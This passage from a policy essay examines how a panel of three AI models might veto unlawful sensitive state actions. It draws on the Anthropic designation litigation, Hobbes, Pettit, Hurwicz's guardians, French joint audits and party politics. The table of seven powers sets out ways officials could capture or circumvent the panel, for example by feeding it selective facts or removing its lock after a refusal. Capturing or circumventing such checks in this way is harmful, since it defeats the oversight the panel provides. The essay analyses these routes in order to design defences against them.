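Existing law would give a panel member only partial protection. Lin's ruling restricts punishment but lets the government stop buying, which is all that substitution requires. Court cases are also slow. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend the designation, and the judges declined in April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. The final decision came nearly seven months after the designation,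 far longer than a president would need to remove a panel member during a crisis.

Congress could deal with the delay by keeping the model on the panel whatever happened to the company. Anthropic's evidence in the California case suggests this is feasible, because an installed copy of Claude doesn't change and works without its developer. If the government blacklisted the developer after a refusal, the installed copy could keep voting until its term ended. Officials would gain nothing on the panel by attacking the company, though they might still do it to warn others.

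There has to be some way to remove a model that someone has sabotaged, and the designation of Anthropic suggests several safeguards:

- **A separate investigator.** Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.
- **Notice and a reply.** Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. It could have corrected the mistake about remote access in a letter.
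- **A replacement that officials can't choose.** Drawing the next model by lot from several approved ones would make it harder to swap a strict model for a lenient one.

A rule against retaliation would have to cover all of a developer's federal business. Congress could borrow the test that Lin applied, which requires the government to prove that it *would* have acted the same way without the protected conduct, not just that it *could* have. The law could apply that test automatically to any contract that officials cancelled within, say, two years of a refusal. It should also ban boycotts by contractors and forbid using the Defense Production Act to make a developer retrain a model that sits on the panel.

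None of this would help if officials never offer a contract in the first place. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced its boycott by "quietly declining" to hire companies that ignored it. The simplest remedy would be to ban panel members from other government work during their terms, which would leave officials with less to withhold. This would be expensive, because the public would have to pay leading developers enough to give up that work. The government would also lose the use of their best models elsewhere. Congress could limit the ban to military and police contracts, where a panel's refusals would cause the most resentment.

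## Does the panel need someone above it?

Fixed terms, sealed votes and bans on retaliation work only if somebody outside the panel writes them into law and enforces them. Supporters can still rightly say that the vote has no one at the top, because none of the three systems can overrule the others and nobody can overrule all three. But officials handle an order several times before the vote and again after it, and someone who controls one of those steps may be able to get their way without overruling any of the systems.

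### Seven powers outside the vote

Even if the three systems are honest, capable and independent of one another, a president who wants to send armed drones against an unarmed crowd might be able to do so with any one of the powers in the table.

| Power | How the president could use it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the members | Fill the seats with systems from three unrelated companies that all defer to the president's lawyers |
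| Deciding which actions count as sensitive | Classify the deployment as a training exercise, which needs no vote |
| Supplying the facts | Send the panel only the reports that mention gunmen |
| Writing the standard | Issue a rule that treats any blocked road as a rebellion |
| Approving updates | Accept new versions that refuse less often and reject those that refuse more often |
| Declaring an emergency | Suspend the agreement rule for 30 days and send the drones on the first |
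| Carrying out the result | Have technicians remove the lock after the panel refuses |

For four of these powers, the law can set a default that makes a referee unnecessary. If nobody can agree on a new member, the old one stays. If officials disagree about whether a deployment is sensitive, it goes to a vote. If nobody approves an update, the panel keeps the version it has. The existing legal standard applies until the legislature changes it. But a panel that keeps its models for two years may have to judge files written by a far more capable AI.

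The existing standard may also favour the president. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether there is a danger that justifies calling out the militia. Later courts have allowed some review of such decisions. But where a statute leaves that judgement to the president, three honest systems would have to respect the president's decision.

No default can supply the facts the panel needs, so somebody has to. Letting the city's mayor add evidence helps, but the president's staff would still control any evidence from satellites and informers.

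In an emergency, a consul of the Roman republic, usually on the Senate's advice, named somebody else dictator for up to six months, so the people who declared the emergency did not hold the power it created. This arrangement lasted for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar held the office without the time limit. The panel's rules could divide power similarly by letting a president ask to suspend the panel for a few days and letting only legislators grant the request.

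Giving each of the seven powers to a different official would prevent any one person from becoming an apex, but the president would then need to win over only one of the seven, much as an official under substitution needs only one willing supplier. If each had a 5 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others, at least one would do so about 30 per cent of the time. If each power needed the consent of two such officials, the chance that both would give in for at least one power would be under 2 per cent.

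### Hobbes's argument for a final authority

Requiring two consents at each of seven steps creates many opportunities for deadlock, and the classic argument against divided power starts from that danger. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit, 2024) traces the argument to the French jurist Jean Bodin, who published his case for absolute government in 1576, four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. Bodin held that laws are commands, so somebody must give them. He argued that two commanders might contradict each other, so there must be only one, either a monarch or an assembly that decides by majority. He also held that whoever gives the commands cannot be subject to them.

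Thomas Hobbes took up this view in *Leviathan* (1651) and added a regress argument. To hold a sovereign to the law, a state would need a judge with the power to punish the sovereign. That judge would then be the real sovereign and would need another judge, and so on without end.

If the panel refuses the president's order and the president replies that the panel has misread the law, then by Hobbes's argument somebody has to settle the dispute. If a court settles it, Hobbes would call the court sovereign. If the court's ruling depends on whether a general obeys it, he would call the general sovereign instead.

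The philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the modern theory of non-domination in books such as *On the People's Terms* (2012), agrees that a state needs a final authority, but denies that this authority must be one of the state's parts. He compares Hobbes and Bodin to a visitor who has seen all the colleges at Oxford and then asks to see the university, not realizing that the university is the colleges working together under common rules. In the same way, the final authority can be the whole arrangement of voters, legislature, courts and executive, as long as their rules produce one coherent body of law. Pettit sets out the underlying theory of sovereignty in *The State* (2023).

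According to Pettit's lecture handout *The Elusive Sovereign*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Hans Kelsen agreed with Hobbes that a mixed constitution has no sovereign, but thought it could still be a state because its officials follow shared procedures for deciding what the law is.

Both replies defeat the claim that a state without an apex is impossible. They also help distinguish an apex from someone who has the last word on a single question. A judge who decides whether a deployment is a sensitive state action has the last word on that, but she can't choose the panel's members, fund them or launch a drone. Legislators can rewrite the statute she applied. The panel can have several people above it in this limited sense without having an apex.

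Neither reply gives a reason for the general to obey the judge. Both assume that the parts follow the rules, while Hobbes thought that "powers divided mutually destroy each other".

Pettit tentatively suggests that the United States disperses power too widely and that Australia does better with fewer points at which somebody can block a decision. A lobby in Washington may need to persuade only a few legislators, or even one, to stop a policy, whereas a lobby in Canberra has to win over a whole party or a senior minister. An agreement rule strongly resembles the American arrangement, because anyone who wants to stop an order needs only one of three systems to refuse. Pettit's argument is therefore another reason to apply the rule to very few actions, and to those that human police can take over.

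### Who guards the guards?

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treats this as a question about enforcement. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends and enforcement seems impossible.

Leonid Hurwicz proposes arranging guards in a circle, so that none ranks above the others. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are enough, but Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make people behave honestly.

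Some invented numbers show how much depends on that condition. The treasure is worth 90. Losing his job for taking a bribe would cost a guard 200, and an honest guard 3 has an even chance of catching guard 2. Guard 2 therefore expects a bribe to cost him 100, which is more than the whole treasure, so guard 1 can't afford to corrupt him. If guard 2 instead believes that guard 3 will take a share and keep quiet, the expected cost falls to zero and a small bribe is enough. Only guard 2's expectation about guard 3 has changed. Hurwicz observes more generally that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in staying within the law when everybody else is breaking it.

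Economists often call an arrangement stable if no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz also objects that this analysis usually covers only legal strategies, while the "true game" includes illegal ones. The rules allow members of a panel only to approve or refuse, but someone can also forge a signature, threaten a developer's chief executive or cut through the lock. A rule is properly enforced only when obeying it is more attractive than moves like these.

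Hurwicz names several things that can make them less attractive:

- **Physical devices** need no guard while they work. His example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The panel's lock is a device of this kind, although somebody still has to maintain it.
- **Ambition** can lead officials to expose corruption. In one of Hurwicz's cases, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials organised a sting that also advanced their own careers.
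- **Voters** can remove supervisors who tolerate corrupt guards, so they can act as the top level of guards without needing anyone above them.
- **"Intervenors"** are people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discipline others.

The last idea gives the panel's supporters a good argument, because nobody can bribe a well-trained model with money or a promotion. If guard 2 knows that guard 3 is incorruptible, he won't take guard 1's bribe either, so one model that reliably refuses can help keep the humans around it honest. But an intervenor also needs the means to influence other people, and although the panel can withhold a signature, it can't dismiss the technician who removes the lock.

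The panel's members all watch the president, but none of them watches the people who choose the members, write the standard or declare emergencies. The panel therefore doesn't form a circle in which everyone is watched. The people outside it have to watch one another, with voters as the last resort. Hurwicz assumes free elections, which a president with armed drones on the streets might be able to prevent.

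### Two audit firms and one client

Since 1966, French company law has required listed companies to have two independent firms audit the same accounts, according to *Joint Audit in France* (2022) by H3C, then the country's audit regulator. Lawmakers later extended the requirement to other companies that prepare consolidated accounts. *Rapport de suivi du marché 2025* (2025), by H3C's successor, H2A, lists the requirement as still in force.

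The two firms divide the audit and review each other's work. They publish a joint opinion, or separate opinions if they disagree. This is a weaker check than an agreement rule, because neither firm does the whole audit and a disagreement doesn't stop the company from acting.

The audited company chooses both firms. Service-Public.fr's official guidance, *La désignation d'un commissaire aux comptes est-elle obligatoire ?* (2023), explains that shareholders appoint the auditors on the board's proposal and that the two auditors must not belong to the same practice. The auditors have some security once appointed. A speaker told the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale that they serve at least six years and may not resign midway, and credited these rules and the joint audit with improving quality.

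Statistical studies have struggled to find the improvement. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality*, compared large French companies with large companies in 15 other European countries, using 2,013 company-years from 2009 to 2016. Auditors are supposed to stop managers from manipulating the accounts, so the study looked for signs of manipulation. Its main measure was

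unexplained working capital = this year's working capital − (last year's working capital / last year's sales) × this year's sales,

which it divided by the company's total assets. A large gap in either direction can mean that managers have moved profits between years. French companies did not differ significantly from the others. By a second measure they may have done worse, because they were more likely to report profits that only just beat a target. Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of one law, but Denmark provides a before-and-after test. It required two auditors from 1930 until 2005, and two studies that Garcia-Blandon and colleagues review found that quality did not change when the requirement ended.

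The Danish rule may have been a poor example of a second check. H3C cites research in which one of the two firms received more than 80 per cent of the fees in over half the audits surveyed. French regulators therefore presume that a split of hours and fees is balanced up to 60–40 and unbalanced beyond 70–30. H3C also says that having a second auditor helped to uncover problems at Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud. Those cases are some evidence for a second auditor, though H3C was defending its own system and nobody can know what a single auditor would have found.

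Garcia-Blandon and colleagues mention two ways a second auditor could fail to help or even do harm. Each firm may do less because it relies on the other, and the two may compete to please the client. The developers on a panel could also be tempted to rely on one another. The competition to please arises because the client chooses the auditors, and the EU's two-rating rule has the same weakness.

The choice of audit firms also seems to matter. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* that companies with less family control and more dispersed owners were more likely to hire one of the four largest audit networks. Companies that used two of the four had the smallest unexplained accounting adjustments that raised reported profits. This may be because better-run companies pick better auditors, in which case the quality of the check depends on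 the company it is supposed to restrain.

### Regulators with a government above them

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes *regulatory markets*, which Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They are a remedy for examiners who compete to be lenient, but they put the government above the examiners.

The government first states the result it wants. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators then apply for licences and devise their own tests and rules for achieving that result. Every AI developer must sign up with one of them and follow its rules. Because the regulators compete for customers, they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods.

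The regulators also have a reason to go easy on their customers, and the licence is meant to counter it. If a regulator's methods don't deliver the result, the government can suspend or remove its licence, and the regulator loses all its business. The threat is credible because other regulators can take over its customers. Hadfield compares the scheme to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, although that body has no competitors. It is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers, and a government agency must approve those rules.

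Hadfield writes that the model's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators. That is reasonable when the government is supervising companies, but a panel examines the government itself. A president who could remove a member's licence would have the power that the panel is supposed to deny them.

Part of the scheme would still be useful. A licensing body could test the panel's members on a secret set of lawful and unlawful orders, and remove any system that approved too many unlawful ones or refused too many lawful ones, regardless of its decisions on real orders. The body would have to answer to someone other than the president, and it would need the technical skill that Hadfield says governments must have to supervise private regulators.

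Another of Hadfield's proposals would need an exception for the panel. She wants a national register of the most advanced models, with penalties for commercial buyers who use an unregistered one, so that officials can quickly halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But whoever controlled the register could also disable a model on the panel hours before a vote. If a suspended model counted as refusing, the president would gain nothing by having it suspended.

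### When one party holds every branch

Dividing the outside powers among the legislature, the courts and the executive helps only if those bodies resist one another. Madison expected them to, because each official would defend his own institution. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American politicians are mostly loyal to their parties instead, so branches controlled by the same party largely stop checking each other.

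The famous investigations of presidents and their agencies fit this argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence services and the Iran-Contra affair, all under divided government. Varol (2017) adds that when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, presidential vetoes almost disappear and Congress hands more power to the executive. The lack of vetoes is weaker evidence than it seems, since a president has little reason to veto bills that allies wrote.

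Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, disputes the emphasis on divided government. He argues that Congress has not yet mounted a sustained defence of its powers when one party controls it and the other holds the presidency, and that disagreement within parties matters more. In 2017, for example, three Republican senators defeated their own president's attempt to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act. If Elinson is right, one party's control of every branch is less dangerous when that party is divided, and an opposition majority protects less than it appears to.

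Judges with life tenure are harder to classify. When the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, both judges in the majority were appointees of President Trump, and the dissenter was an appointee of George H. W. Bush, also a Republican.

### Three choosers and one unlawful order

Congress, the Supreme Court and the president could each choose one system from a list of models that have passed a test on lawful and unlawful orders, and the chosen systems would have to agree before a sensitive state action. The president might then order armed drones into a city under a law that allows this only during an armed rebellion. The reports describe a large march, some broken windows and no weapons.

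The first case is a **divided government**, in which the opposition controls Congress and presidents of both parties appointed the Court's members. The president has chosen the most deferential model on the list, and it accepts the claim of a rebellion. Congress has chosen a strict model, which refuses because no report mentions armed resistance. The Court has chosen a model that predicts how judges would rule, and that model also refuses.

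As with a corrupt supplier, an order like this gets through only if both of the other systems wrongly approve it. The president could try to avoid the vote by declaring an emergency or ordering a general to remove the lock. But congressional leaders would refuse to suspend the vote, and they could hold hearings and cut off funding. The general would know that systems chosen by two branches had found the order illegal and would have good reason to expect a prosecution, which in Hurwicz's terms means that guard 2 expects guard 3 to be honest.

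One party could also control all three bodies, with the same law, lock and list of models. Congress's leaders might choose a model that defers to the president on security, which they sincerely regard as the correct reading of the law, and the Court's majority might hold a similar view and make a similar choice. All three systems could then approve the order without anyone breaking a rule, even though they come from competing developers with no shared owners. The president could announce that three rival companies' systems, chosen by three branches of government, agreed that the order was lawful. That would give a general who might have hesitated without a panel a reason to go ahead.

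If the Court still chose its system independently, the panel would approve the order only when that system made a mistake. Having one seat outside the party's control is therefore very valuable, and there are several ways to protect one.

**Staggered terms** would slow a takeover. If each system served nine years and one seat came up every three years, a party that controlled everything for four years could fill at most two of the three seats. Since 1969, no party has held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for more than four years in a row. The Court's seat is less secure, because one party's appointees can hold a majority on the Court for decades.

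Requiring a two-thirds vote in Congress to replace a model on the panel would make the parties agree on the new one, and the old model would stay if they couldn't. Pettit makes a related argument that confirming judges by a bare Senate majority lets presidents choose them with party in mind.

Drawing the panel's models by lot from the approved list would mean that nobody chose them individually. The power to shape the panel would then pass to whoever wrote the list and the test for getting onto it.

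**A seat for the opposition** follows most directly from Levinson and Pildes's argument. The largest party outside the government would choose one of the three systems, regardless of which branches it held. It would probably choose the strictest, but every model on the list would already have shown that it approves lawful orders.

American courts might not allow Congress or an opposition party to choose a model for the panel. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the commission that enforces election law. In 1991 it struck down a board of members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. Although a model is not an official, choosing one would give Congress or the party a share in carrying out the law, which is what the Court objected to.

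Countries with parliamentary systems would need different choosers. In Australia, the majority in the lower house selects the prime minister, so separate seats for that chamber and the executive would usually belong to the same party. An ombudsman or the electoral commission, both of which Pettit counts among Australia's independent centres of power, might fill one of those seats instead. An opposition seat would also work there, as long as the ruling party could not ban its rivals and fill the seat with an opposition it controlled.
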